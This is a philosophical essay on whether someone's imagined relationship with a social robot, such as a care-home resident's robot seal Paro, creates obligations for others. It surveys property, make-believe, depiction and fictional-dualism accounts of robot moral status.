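# Whether robots are more than mere things: imagined status and what it asks of others

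## The question and the terms it needs

Social robots are built to interact with people much as a person or an animal would. Some people who live with one come to treat it as a pet, a companion or a someone, often while knowing that it is a machine. Philosophers who write about robots have mostly asked whether such a machine could have moral claims of its own. A different question is whether other people, who see only a machine, have any obligation to go along when someone treats a robot as more than a thing.

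Many of the real cases come from care homes. Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal and responds when people handle it, is a standard example of a social robot, and *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) uses it to illustrate the term. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 19 studies of robot pets in care homes, 15 of which were about Paro. Residents hugged the robots, stroked them and confided in them. One woman told a seal that she would put a leash round its neck when it was grown up. Another resident said of hers, "I know it is an inanimate object but I can't help but love her." *IT’S MY BUDDY* (Hung and Chaudhury, 2019), a Canadian study of ten hospital patients with dementia, takes its title from the way they talked about the seal. Care staff, however, often called the same robot a "tool", and a few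 dismissed it as "that toy".

Person A imagines robot R as more than a thing, and person B does not. Does A's imagining give B any duty that B would not otherwise have? B may already have many duties concerning R. If R belongs to somebody else, for example, B may not smash it, just as B may not smash a stranger's kettle. We can test whether a duty depends on A's imagining by removing the imagining, keeping everything else about the case fixed, and seeing whether B still has the duty.

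In an invented case, Ruth lives in a care home and treats a robot seal as her pet. She calls it "he", talks to it in the mornings and dislikes leaving it in a cold room. Her mind is clear, and if asked she will say that there are motors under the fur. Tom, a nurse on her corridor, sees it as an appliance. The home owns the seal, and the manager has told the staff that they may keep it or throw it away, so if Tom has any obligation about how to treat it, that obligation doesn't come from respect for property.

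### Things, patients and two kinds of standing

A mere thing is something that people may use, damage or discard without wronging it, though they may wrong its owner or somebody else by doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of a fingernail, which people need no reason to cut up and throw away. A moral patient is a being that people can wrong. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) contrasts moral agency, the capacity to do right and wrong, with moral patiency, the capacity to be on the receiving end. Most people think of a dog as a moral patient but not a moral agent. Coeckelbergh (2014) asks whether robots have a status like that of a hammer or belong on the list of others whom people once excluded, such as slaves, foreigners, women and animals.

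"Moral status" and "moral standing" are two more names for moral patiency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an entity as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The phrase "for its own sake" is important because people can have excellent reasons to protect something that does not matter for its own sake. Direct standing rests on what the entity itself is, and people owe the resulting duties to the entity. Indirect standing is the protection an entity gets because of duties that people owe to someone else, or to themselves. The encyclopedia warns against inferring moral status from such protection, since a person may have to treat a being *as if* it had moral status, for the good of others, even though it has none. The seriousness of a duty does not settle the matter either, because a very serious duty about the seal could be owed entirely to Ruth.

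Suppose Tom loses his temper and throws the seal at a wall. He may have wronged the seal, Ruth, or no one. The damage looks the same in each case, but a duty to Ruth differs from a duty to the seal in who can waive it and whether it outlasts her. Ruth can release Tom from a duty he owes to her, for example by telling him to throw the seal out because she has grown tired of it. She could not release him from a duty to the seal, just as a dog's owner cannot make it all right for a neighbour to torment the dog. If Ruth died, a duty to the seal would continue as before, while a duty to her would lapse or shrink to whatever people owe the dead.

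They also differ in whom they bind. Reasons that come from moral status are impartial, meaning that every moral agent has them. A parent has one reason not to kill his child because the child is his and another because of the child's status, while a stranger has only the second. So if the seal had standing because of what it is, Tom, the night cleaner and a visiting plumber would all owe it the same, and they would have owed it before Ruth moved in. Indirect standing can bind some people and not others, because it depends on their having the relevant duties to Ruth, and a nurse may well have more of those than a plumber.

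Philosophers make "what it is" more precise with the notion of an intrinsic property, a feature that a thing has in itself, whatever others think of it, such as the capacity to feel pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) contrasts mass, which a thing has purely because of how it is, with weight, which depends on how it interacts with the world. The philosopher David Lewis suggested a test based on duplicates, in which any perfect duplicate of a thing must share its intrinsic properties. Two robot seals from the same production line could be identical to the last screw, with one on Ruth's lap and the other boxed in a warehouse. They would have the same mass and circuitry, but only one would be Ruth's pet, so being Ruth's pet is extrinsic.

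Imagined status is extrinsic in the same way. It is the more-than-thing status that a person gives a robot in imagination, play or feeling, whether or not the person believes the robot has it. When Ruth takes to the seal, nothing inside the seal has to change. In a standard philosophical example, Xanthippe became a widow when her husband Socrates died, because of a change in him and not in her. She was still really a widow, and people may well have owed her something because of it. So the fact that imagined status is extrinsic doesn't show that it makes no moral difference.

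### Believing, imagining and doubting

Ruth might tuck the same blanket round the seal whether she believes that it feels the cold, imagines that it does, or is unsure, so her conduct does not show what she thinks about it. Nyholm et al. use "anthropomorphize" for the human tendency to attribute human qualities to animals, objects and machines, and mention a child who talks about her teddy bear being sad. Attribution in this broad sense covers both treating something as having a property and judging that it has one, and the child may be doing either.

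The difference affects how Tom could reply. If Ruth believed that the seal felt the cold, Tom could show her the sensors and the wiring and explain why he thinks she is mistaken, and they would be disagreeing about a fact. If she only imagines that it feels the cold, he would tell her nothing new by pointing at the motors, just as a child who puts a bottle to a doll's mouth isn't mistaken about what the doll is. When she asks him to be gentle, she isn't asking him to share a belief. If Ruth were instead unsure whether the seal felt the cold, she could ask Tom to take care in case it did. He might accept that the worry is reasonable and argue about how likely it is to be true.

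The care-home studies seem to include both believers and imaginers. The resident who called her robot inanimate and loved it anyway plainly had no false belief about it. The woman with the leash told the company that the seal understood everything. Abbott and colleagues take remarks like hers as a sign that residents regarded the robots as live creatures, and some surely did. But people also say such things in play, and a researcher who can only hear what residents say and watch them stroke the robot cannot always tell belief from play.

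Imagining is the purest case for the question about A and B, because they may agree on every fact about R. Ruth, as described, knows what Tom knows, so if he owes her or the seal anything, it is not because she has noticed something he missed.

### The property view

On the property view, moral status depends on intrinsic properties, usually mental ones. To settle whether something is a moral patient, one finds out which of these properties it has and then asks whether a thing with those properties can be wronged. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* describes the approach based on what a robot "is" as the most widely accepted in the debate over robots.

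In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) gives an account of moral status that many readers will find close to common sense. He begins with the idea of acting for something's sake. Tormenting a cat for fun is wrong, and the harm to the cat is enough to make it wrong, so the cat matters in her own right. We can act for something's sake only if it has interests. On his analysis, a thing has moral status if and only if it has interests of its own, moral agents have some obligation about how they treat it, and that obligation is based on those interests.

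DeGrazia holds that all and only sentient beings have interests, where sentience is the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. He uses "pleasant" and "unpleasant" broadly, to include satisfaction, frustration and any form of caring. A being that finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant cannot care what happens to it, so it has no point of view from which anything could be better or worse. He also thinks it would be a kind of bigotry to give no weight to a being that did have a point of view. On his view, sentience is therefore both necessary and sufficient for moral status.

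In DeGrazia's examples, a car needs oil, a beautiful painting needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, and the moon needs not to be obliterated to go on existing. None of them has an interest in these things, because none of them experiences what happens to it. Ruth's seal needs a charged battery just as the car needs oil. DeGrazia says that present-day robots process information, but that sentience also requires a capacity to feel. So the seal has no interests, and by this standard it is a mere thing.

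The argument depends mostly on the claim that only sentient beings have interests, which DeGrazia says he has motivated but not proved. Other versions of the property view require a different property. Kant's required autonomy, the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning, which a robot seal also lacks. The factual premise, that present robots do not feel, is not easy to establish. With animals we can look for a nervous system like ours or a shared evolutionary history, but DeGrazia points out that robots have neither. This is perhaps a small worry for a robot seal, though it would be a larger one for much more capable machines. The seal has touch sensors and a repertoire of movements, and it is hard to find anyone in the debate who argues that it suffers.

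On this view, a sentient robot would have moral status whether or not it was alive. DeGrazia assumes that robots could in principle become conscious, because nobody knows enough about minds and bodies to rule it out. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* starts from the premise that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, and similarly concludes that some possible AIs would deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of human beings. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), however, reports an argument by Moosavi that machine learning brings machines no closer to having "a good of one's own". These positions concern machines that people might build, and they leave little to disagree about in the case of the robot in Ruth's lap.

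Ordinary opinion about robots in general seems to agree. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* describes research by Pauketat and Anthis in which people placed "robots" and "artificial intelligence" at the edge of their moral circle, further out than apple trees and murderers. The moral circle is the boundary around the beings a person counts as moral patients. But the finding is about robots as a category, and someone who places them that far out may still be fond of a particular robot, as Ruth is.

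Some philosophers conclude from the property view that nobody can have duties to present-day robots. Relational theorists such as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject the view's starting point and look to the relations people have with an entity. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* distinguishes whether a robot *can* be a moral patient, which depends on its capacities, from whether it *should* count as one. One can also accept the property view and leave Ruth's case open, since Tom may be right about what the seal is and still owe Ruth something because of it.

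### Six demands on Tom

"Going along with it" could mean a great deal or very little. Ruth, or someone speaking up for her, might ask Tom for any of the following, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. *Not to damage the seal in her sight.* Tom may do what he likes with it elsewhere, provided that she does not have to watch.

2. *Not to damage it at all.* This one holds in the storeroom at night, when Ruth is asleep and would never find out. A duty that rests only on sparing her distress has trouble reaching that far.

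3. *Not to ridicule her.* Now the demand covers what Tom says as well as what he does with his hands. The risk is a real one. Studies collected in *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* describe people who seemed embarrassed to be interacting with the robot, and a worry that a "toylike" companion makes adults feel treated as children.

4. *To speak of it as she does.* Keeping a straight face is no longer enough. Tom has to call the seal "he" and ask how he slept, which some people would find a harmless courtesy and others a small dishonesty.

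5. *To bear a cost for it.* The cost might be money, since Koh, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*, put the price of a Paro at about 8,000 Australian dollars, against 250 to 300 for a simpler robot cat or dog. More often it would be time. At one British hospital the staff found the cleaning routine for the seal long and onerous. The cost of refusing can fall on the resident: in the Australian home that Koh and colleagues studied, a resident's daughter had been ready to protest if anyone took the robot pets away.

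6. *To accept it as a moral patient.* All the other demands concern Tom's conduct, and he could meet every one of them while thinking the seal an appliance. This one concerns his judgement. He would have to hold that the seal itself can be wronged, and he cannot come to hold that simply because Ruth would like him to. He would need a reason to think it true.

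## What people are doing when they treat a robot as more than a thing

Ruth talks to the seal every morning, and she knows there are motors under its fur. People treat robots much as they would a person or a pet, while recognising that the robots are machines. Clark and Fischer (2022) call this the "social artifact puzzle" in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. On an online forum, owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, wrote that Aibo got angry or sad, that they cared about him as a pal, and that he was part of the family. Yet 75% of the postings also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

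The explanations on offer disagree about whether someone like Ruth believes something about the robot, imagines it, or simply reacts to it.

### Reactions and ratings

In 1996 Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed the media equation, the idea that people respond socially to computers, robots and other media, automatically and unconsciously. In one experiment a computer taught people some facts in either a male or a female voice. People who had heard the male voice later said that the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and people who had heard the female voice said the reverse. Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, describe another experiment, in which people gave politer feedback about a computer tutor when the computer itself asked for it than when they filled in a paper form. When asked, participants in this research said that it was inappropriate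 to attribute human traits to computers, so presumably their politeness did not come from a belief that the computer had feelings. On this account, when the seal moves as Ruth strokes it, she responds as she would to an animal, perhaps without believing or pretending anything.

Automatic reactions can't fully explain how people treat robots, because people vary so much. Clark and Fischer collect figures on how often people returned a robot's greeting. The rate was 97% in one study of children and teenagers, 78% in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and 40% with a talking wheelchair in a laboratory. The robots and settings differed too much for a fair comparison, but most people who met the wheelchair would probably have returned its greeting if the response were automatic. Reeves replied that some reactions do bypass thought, like the lurch in the stomach when the camera in an IMAX film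 goes over a mountain ridge. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, accept that such reactions help make dealings with robots seem real. Tom probably has them too. If he dropped the seal and it cried out, he might wince and still think of it as an appliance.

Other psychologists, including Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, start from the fact that people know more about humans than about other kinds of agent. When something puzzles people, they attribute human traits to it to make sense of it. Researchers often measure these attributions with ratings. In a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, people rated 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, God and a robot. They gave the robot a low score for experience (hunger, pain, fear) and a moderate one for agency (self-control, memory). If such ratings reflect beliefs, someone who rates a robot seal highly for experience has a mistaken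 theory about it.

Clark and Fischer doubt that people who attribute a mind to a robot literally believe it has one. The people in a 2007 study had not met the robot, "Kismet", but had only read a paragraph about it. The paragraph called the robot "he" and described him picking up social signals and sending back his own, so it already presented a character rather than machinery. In another study, people rated how much a pillow that could give hugs had "a mind of its own". Clark and Fischer think they must have taken the phrase as a metaphor, and predict that they would have said no if asked whether the pillow literally had a mind. That prediction may be wrong for some people, but we can't tell which ones from their ratings.

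Quick suggests in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022) that people may not need to infer or imagine anything. Quick draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. Someone who sees a man crying may see directly that he is sad. Ruth could see the seal as contented in the same way and still deny, on reflection, that it is. Similarly, two lines can go on looking unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal.

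### Make-believe with a prop

The philosopher Kendall Walton developed an account of make-believe in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), mainly to explain how people engage with novels, paintings and plays. In one of his examples, children playing in a wood decide that tree stumps are bears. The stumps are props, and the decision creates a rule that wherever there is a stump, the players are to imagine a bear. The props and the rule together determine what is true in the game. If a thicket contains a stump that none of the children has noticed, it still contains a bear in the game, and a child who says the thicket is safe is mistaken. Nobody has to believe there is a bear, and no single player can get rid of it by thinking differently.

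Ruth's seal could be a prop in the same way. Suppose that in her game the seal feels cold whenever the room is cold. If the radiator fails overnight, then in the game he is cold, even though Ruth is asleep and doesn't know. If Ruth said he was cold when the radiator was on, a friend who was playing along could correct her by pointing out that he must be warm. They would be discussing what is true in the game, and neither would need a false belief about the seal's motors and sensors.

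The feelings that go with make-believe are real. Clark and Fischer cite a study in which 150 undergraduate women watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, where a mother talks to her friends at her daughter's funeral. About 20% of them cried, and the rest showed bodily changes consistent with sadness. Presumably none of them thought the actress had lost a daughter. In the same way, Ruth's love for the seal can be real, and her grief would be too if somebody threw it out.

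Severson and Carlson see a difficulty in applying this to robots. A child decides who a doll is, but a robot comes with a personality built in. They compare robots with ready-made characters like Batman, whom children mostly pretend to *be*. People do have less creative control over a robot than over a doll, but make-believe in Walton's sense never required much control. The children in the wood don't choose where the stumps are, and readers can become absorbed in a novel they didn't write.

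Several philosophers have extended the idea to chatbots. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has a meaning within the make-believe. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe people as imagining that an artificial agent has a life of its own, and consider what people imagine it doing when they are not looking. Roberts takes this further in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026), which Neuroscience News summarises in *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. He argues against realists, who treat a chatbot's fluency as evidence that it has a mind, by asking how a digital system could have the feelings and perceptions that seem to depend on a living body. He proposes that people who reject realism can still explain what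 users are doing as make-believe. In his account, users help create the fiction and take part in it, and the fiction mixes with the real world.

According to the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, Roberts thinks this also explains why people have few qualms about switching a chatbot off or wiping its memory, since they know that "little is at stake, morally speaking". That may be true of many chatbot users, but it doesn't follow from their making believe. Ruth makes believe too, and she dislikes leaving the seal in a cold room. Whether people imagine that a robot suffers when they neglect it depends on the game. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) adds that even if users are engaging with a fiction, ethical concerns remain about their becoming dependent or being exploited.

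### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer class robots as depictions, along with statues, hand puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. A depiction is a physical object that stands for something by looking, moving or sounding like it. A viewer can think about any depiction in three ways. Michelangelo's *David* is a piece of Carrara marble, a statue of a man and, in the viewer's imagination, David getting ready to fight Goliath. Ruth's robot is a collection of fur, motors and sensors, a likeness of a baby seal and, in her imagination, a baby seal. She can switch between these views in a single sentence, for example by saying that he looks sleepy and she had better find the charger.

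People who interact with a depiction also keep track of two layers of activity. On television in 1964, the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen turned his dummy, Charlie McCarthy, towards his daughter Candice, and Charlie asked her to go dancing. She told him it was a great idea. Clark and Fischer say that she *engaged* with the imagined layer, in which Charlie was asking her out, while she *appreciated* that her father was moving the dummy and producing its voice. An audience watching *Hamlet* imagines being in Denmark, but Charlie and robots come into the room where people already are. This is why make-believe with robots can have so many real results, such as a ball actually moving when someone kicks it back and forth with a robot.

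The account helps explain why people differ and why they change their minds so quickly. Clark and Fischer describe three Danish adults, whom they call Arne, Beth and Carl, meeting an English-speaking robot named Smooth. When Smooth said "Cheers!", Beth lifted her glass and said cheers back, although the robot had no arms. She also turned away to talk to Arne in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of an actual guest. Arne looked behind the robot, and Carl stood back and watched it out of the corner of his eye. In Fischer's terms, Beth was a player and the two men were non-players. The men recognised what Beth was doing and chose not to join in, roughly as Tom does with Ruth.

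Clark and Fischer hold that people interpreting a depiction must also consider what its makers intended. Viewers can't take *David* for whoever they like, and if Michelangelo had labelled it "Apple picker", they would see something different. So if Tom insisted that Ruth's robot was meant to be a cat, he would be misreading it, whether or not he was willing to treat it as a pet. By contrast, a driver who begs his car to start can give it any character he likes.

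Many of the psychologists who commented on the article thought it underestimated how seriously people take robots. Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, argue that when people face something that moves and talks, they interact with it as an authentic agent with a mind. Friedman and Tasimi (2023) suggest that people may see robots as genuine agents with more limited capacities and moral rights than humans. Caruana and Cross (2023), in *Autonomous social robots are real in the mind's eye of many*, reject the assumption that people cannot represent robots, correctly or incorrectly, as autonomous agents, and expect this assumption to become harder to defend as robots improve.

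The commentators claim that people see a robot as a real agent. Clark and Fischer reply that saying people see it "as" one admits that it isn't one. This doesn't answer the objection, which is about what people think and could be true even though robots aren't real agents. A walker who mistakes a scarecrow for a farmer sees it as a farmer and also believes that it is one. Clark and Fischer make a better argument when they object to the phrase "mere depictions". People absorbed in *King Lear* are thinking about Lear and not about the actor, so the depiction account predicts absorbed, emotional behaviour.

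But if both sides predict the same behaviour, it is hard to find out which is right. Friedman and Tasimi say that robots present a special challenge for anyone testing the depiction account. This may be because a robot, unlike a painted figure, can take a glass that someone hands it, so playing along with a robot can involve exactly the same movements as dealing with a real agent.

### What the experiments can tell apart

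Much of the experimental evidence fits both belief and make-believe. In a study by Kahn and colleagues (2012), 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie and then answered questions about it. Of these, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell Robovie, so at least 49% said both. Clark and Fischer explain this by saying that the name can refer to either a character who has feelings or a machine that somebody owns. But a child who really believed that Robovie had feelings could also consistently say both, since dogs have feelings and people sell them.

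Severson and Carlson review similar findings about robot dogs. After preschool children had played with one, 66% credited it with mental states, social rapport and moral standing, though only 25% attributed animacy to it. Among 7- to 15-year-olds, 21% said that a robot dog was alive, 74% that it could have feelings, and 90% that it would not be all right to destroy it. The last figure is weak evidence that they saw the robot as more than a thing, because a child might say the same about somebody else's bicycle. Severson and Carlson ask whether the children meant what they said about feelings. They may have been pretending, since roughly two-thirds of children aged 3 to 7 engage in imaginary play. But children also know from about the age of 4 that fictional characters are not real, so they may have been giving their actual opinion.

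Severson and Carlson also consider the possibility that children are coming to think of robots as a new kind of thing, neither alive nor not alive. When Kahn and colleagues asked children whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not commit themselves. One described him as "half living, half not". The idea requires that children really believe such things exist, so evidence that they were pretending would count against it. Severson and Carlson suggest asking children to sort robots, people and dolls into "pretend", "real" or both, but they leave the question open.

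With adults, researchers have often measured emotion. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013) showed people one of two videos of Pleo, a small dinosaur robot. In one, a man fed and stroked it, and in the other he punched it, choked it and banged its head on a table. People who watched the violent video were more aroused, and afterwards they reported more pity for Pleo and more anger at the man. Clark and Fischer think the pity was for the character, not the machine. That is plausible, given how people react to films, but viewers who thought Pleo could suffer would also have felt pity. Questions about sympathy can't distinguish these explanations either. Quick points out that one study of "empathy" for robots measured it by asking people how sorry they felt for the protagonist, which people can also feel for a fictional character such as Ophelia.

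Suzuki and colleagues (2015) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, to compare people's responses to human and robot hands in pain. EEG can pick up reactions that are too quick for people to edit, as they can edit their answers to questions. But Reeves would expect such quick reactions whether or not people believe that the robot is hurt. EEG is therefore better suited to testing whether a sight affects people than to finding out what they think they are looking at.

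Darling and colleagues (2015) studied whether people hesitate more to strike a robot when they are given a story about its life. According to *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, such a story may make people more hesitant, though perhaps only those who are already high in empathy. This is better evidence of imagining than the videos provide, because a name and a personal history are what a novelist would use to make readers care about a character, and they give no evidence about whether a machine can feel. The 2015 study isn't conclusive, since people sometimes come to believe things because they heard a good story.

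For one study, Banks asked 442 people in the United States to each watch a video of one of three robots, all called Ray, and then write three short stories in which a human treated Ray in some good or bad way. In the stories about harm, Banks counted 131 mentions of physical attack, 54 of verbal attack and 51 of treating Ray as an object. Some characters harmed Ray by saying that it was just a robot. In a story about unfairness, Ray arrives at a deli in a party of four, and the hostess asks if they mean three.

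So people with very little experience of social robots could easily imagine one as a victim. But Banks had asked for stories, and people can write about a robot victim without believing that robots can be victims. The analysis also excluded responses that rejected a question's premise, which is where we would expect to find people like Tom.

How people act when something is at stake may be more revealing. Clark and Fischer note that an audience horrified by the stabbing of Polonius doesn't rush onto the stage or call an ambulance. They also imagine a woman who sees a forklift truck hit a man and then sees the same happen to a robot. She would run to help the man and call an ambulance, but with the robot she would take her time and contact whoever was responsible for it. If Ruth's seal stopped moving one morning, a researcher could learn more from whether she called a technician or a vet than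 from whether she cried.

### Evidence, and rules for players

If Ruth believed that the seal felt the cold, Tom could answer her with evidence. But if she were right, it would matter to him as much as to her, because anyone who left the seal in a cold room would be making it suffer.

Make-believe doesn't answer to evidence in this way. A flat battery may interrupt Ruth's make-believe, but it doesn't refute anything, and she can start again when the seal has charged. Nor does her make-believe oblige Tom to do anything. The rule about the stumps governs what the players are to imagine, so a child in the game who ignores the bear in the thicket is making a mistake, but a man walking his dog through the wood is not. Paula Sweeney's "fictional dualism" develops a similar thought into a view about the moral standing of robots.

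Tom could decide to play. If he asked Ruth how the seal had slept, he would be accepting her rule, and it would then be odd of him to add that seals like this one don't sleep. But he could stop whenever he liked, and while he played, the rule would settle only what was true in the game. If he left the seal by an open window, it might be true in the game that he was being cruel to it, as it is true in *Hamlet* that the prince kills Polonius. Tom would not actually have been cruel to the seal, just as the actor who plays Hamlet has not killed anybody.

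So the rules of make-believe apply only to the people who play, and require them only to imagine things. Tom may still have other kinds of reasons to be careful. The man in the wood breaks no rule if he sits on a stump, but he may spoil the afternoon for the real children playing there.

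## The view that imagined status binds nobody else

Some philosophers think that Tom owes the seal nothing, however Ruth sees it. The case for this has three steps:

1. A moral patient must be able to fare well or ill.
2. Imagining that a thing can fare well or ill does not make it able to.
3. So nobody can turn a thing into a moral patient just by imagining that it is one.

If the seal feels nothing, Tom doesn't wrong it by leaving it in a cold room, even if every resident in the home imagines it shivering.

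### Why imagining creates no patient

The first step follows from DeGrazia's account, in which moral status requires interests and interests require sentience. The philosopher Frances Kamm challenged him with the case of angel-like beings who are conscious and prefer to follow the moral law, but never find anything pleasant or unpleasant. Stopping them from acting on their values might seem to be against their interests, even though they would feel nothing. DeGrazia replies that if they care whether they succeed, failure would frustrate them, so they are sentient, and if they are completely indifferent, nothing can hurt them. He suggests that we ascribe moral status largely to mark that a being is vulnerable. On this view, an all-powerful God might deserve reverence but would have no moral status, because nothing could harm him.

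DeGrazia holds this only tentatively, and he offers unpersuaded readers an amended account that gives moral status to conscious beings with values even if they can't feel. This doesn't give the seal moral status, because it has neither consciousness nor values. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), another defence of the property view, emphasises rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. Ruth can't give the seal any of these by imagining them either, so the argument doesn't depend on choosing sentience as the basis of moral status.

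McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, state the general principle that two things cannot differ in whether they are moral patients unless they also differ in their mental abilities. The seal on Ruth's lap and its duplicate in the warehouse both have no mental abilities, so they have the same moral status. McLaughlin and Rose say that if a witch's spell made a broomstick sentient, the broomstick would have moral rights. Ruth has not changed the seal in any such way, only how she thinks about it.

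In *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, Köhler (2023) tests the principle with two thought experiments from the philosophy of mind, which keep a thing's behaviour the same and vary whether it has a mind. In the first, engineers list every input that a particular woman could receive, together with how she would respond, and put the list on a chip. A creature controlled by the chip would behave just as she does, but only by looking up what to do. Köhler thinks that if a boulder were about to crush either the woman or the creature, we should obviously save the woman. He says the best explanation is that the creature has no mind.

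In the second case, everyone on Earth acts as one neuron, following instructions about whom to phone, and together they run a robot body that behaves like a human. Someone who thinks this system has no mind will readily shut it down to save a person. If we convinced her it did have a mind, she would probably find the choice much harder. Köhler concludes that our judgements about moral status tend to follow our judgements about minds. He argues against John Danaher, who proposes that we give a robot the same moral status as any being whose behaviour it roughly matches.

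These cases show that many of us already think this way, but they don't prove that we are right. In *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, Torrance contrasts realists, who think moral status and the capacity for experience are both objective, with social relationists, who deny that either is. A relationist could accept everything Köhler says about our present judgements and still recommend that we change them.

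The second step needs a defence, even though it may seem obvious, because people create some facts by treating things in a certain way. A banknote is worth ten pounds because enough people accept it at that value. Perhaps a seal could become a moral patient in a similar way.

Suppose another resident, Elsie, also plays with the seal. Ruth imagines he loves having his fur brushed, and Elsie imagines he hates it. If they disagreed about a cat, at least one of them would be wrong, and they could find out which by watching the cat. With the seal, each can be right in her own game. If their imagining gave the seal real interests, brushing it would be both good and bad for it, and Tom would have no way of treating it well. If only Ruth's imagining counts, because the seal is her pet, then Tom is deferring to her authority over the seal, which looks like something he owes to Ruth.

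### A machine with a character laid over it

Anyone who accepts this argument still has to explain why people feel so strongly about robots. When a cat is in pain, our pity often makes us notice that the cat matters. The United States military once tested an insect-like robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. The *Washington Post* reported that the colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it because he couldn't bear to watch the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg. His distress might likewise have made him notice that the robot mattered.

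Paula Sweeney, a philosopher at the University of Aberdeen, thinks people who feel for a robot are responding to a fiction. In *A fictional dualism model of social robots* (2021), she proposes that we think of a social robot as a mechanical object, made of fur, motors and sensors, with a fictional overlay. The overlay is a character with wants, needs and feelings, which people imagine and come to think of as part of the robot. Someone who pities a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa does so because she has given it a character whose desires the sofa is frustrating.

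Sweeney thinks dealing with a social robot is an unfamiliar mixture of reading a novel, where the author has already decided what the character does and says, and playing with a teddy bear, where the child makes up the bear's whole psychological life. Paro's designers chose how it moves, looks, feels and sounds, but Ruth decides what sort of seal he is and what he wants. She has done this so often that she would need some effort to separate the character from the machine.

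Her feelings are reasonable on this account. Sweeney is concerned with empathy in particular, since people can be sad about a lost wedding ring without feeling anything on the ring's behalf. She doesn't think that people who empathise with robots are irrational, overly sentimental or in danger. They can switch between responding to the character and recognising that the object feels nothing. She describes a workshop in which Kate Darling and Hannes Gassert gave people small robot dinosaurs to play with, then asked them to tie the robots up and hit them. Many refused, although everyone knew that the robots were only simulating pain. One woman pitied the character but acted on her pity in a way that makes sense only with a machine, by taking out the robot's battery. She later admitted, sheepishly, that she had wanted to spare it the pain.

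Sweeney thinks it is a mistake to infer from this empathy that the robot deserves moral consideration. She accepts that the colonel's pity may have felt just like pity for an injured sniffer dog, but this doesn't put the robot in the same moral category as the dog. To draw that conclusion, we would first have to show that the feeling is morally significant in the same way in both cases. If the colonel was responding to a fictional character, we should compare his pity with other feelings about fiction.

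A reader may feel real grief when Anna Karenina dies without thinking that Tolstoy wronged Anna. Sweeney points out that few people would support a law against harming fictional characters, however much the audience cries. Neither the reader nor her husband, who has never opened the book, has a duty to Anna. He may have some duty to his wife, such as not to laugh at her, but that is because she is upset. In *Social Robots* (2023), Sweeney calls emotional attachment to robots a natural continuation of our relationship to fiction and values it as "life-enhancing".

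The comparison isn't exact, because nobody who reads the novel can change what happens to Anna, while Tom can change what happens to the seal in Ruth's game by leaving it in a cold room or throwing it out. But novelists can also change what happens to their characters. Suppose a novelist is publishing a story in instalments, and her readers beg her to spare the hero. If she kills him in the last instalment, she may let her readers down, but she hasn't wronged the hero, because there is no such person to wrong. Tom would be in the same position if he threw out the seal, at least as far as the character is concerned.

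A more serious problem with relying on fictional dualism alone is that something can be a moral patient even if people have imagined a character for it. Sweeney suggests in a note that people may also invent inner lives for animals. A dog's owner might imagine that her dog holds a grudge against the postman when it doesn't. The dog would have a fictional overlay, but it could still feel pain, and anyone who kicked it would wrong it. To conclude that Tom can't wrong the seal, we also need to know that the machine itself feels nothing. Sweeney accepts that what goes on inside a robot still matters, and says that robots might one day deserve rights for reasons other than our attachment to them.

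Sweeney also gives a practical reason for thinking about robots in this way. Paro can comfort people who can't look after a living animal. If it had an animal's rights, somebody would have to check that its users weren't abusing it, and it would probably become useless for its purpose. This is a good reason not to regulate robot seals unnecessarily, but it isn't evidence that they lack moral status. Protecting laboratory animals is also inconvenient, and we don't conclude that the animals can't be wronged.

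### Bryson on what we choose to build

Joanna Bryson, who has worked on humanoid robots, has a separate argument about what would happen if people treated robots as moral patients. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, says the title means that robots should be "servants you own", not people you own. She argues that people design, make and own robots, and determine their goals. Bryson (2015), in *Clones should not be slaves*, agrees that nobody should own a moral subject. But she argues that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects.

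Bryson's first worry is about resources. People have a limited amount of time and attention for relationships, and they may spend it on a machine instead of other people. A robot is also an easier companion, because its owner can delete an embarrassing moment from its memory or turn it off to get an early night. Bryson would judge each person's involvement with a robot by how much they give it, what they give up for it, and whether the benefits to them outweigh the losses to everyone affected.

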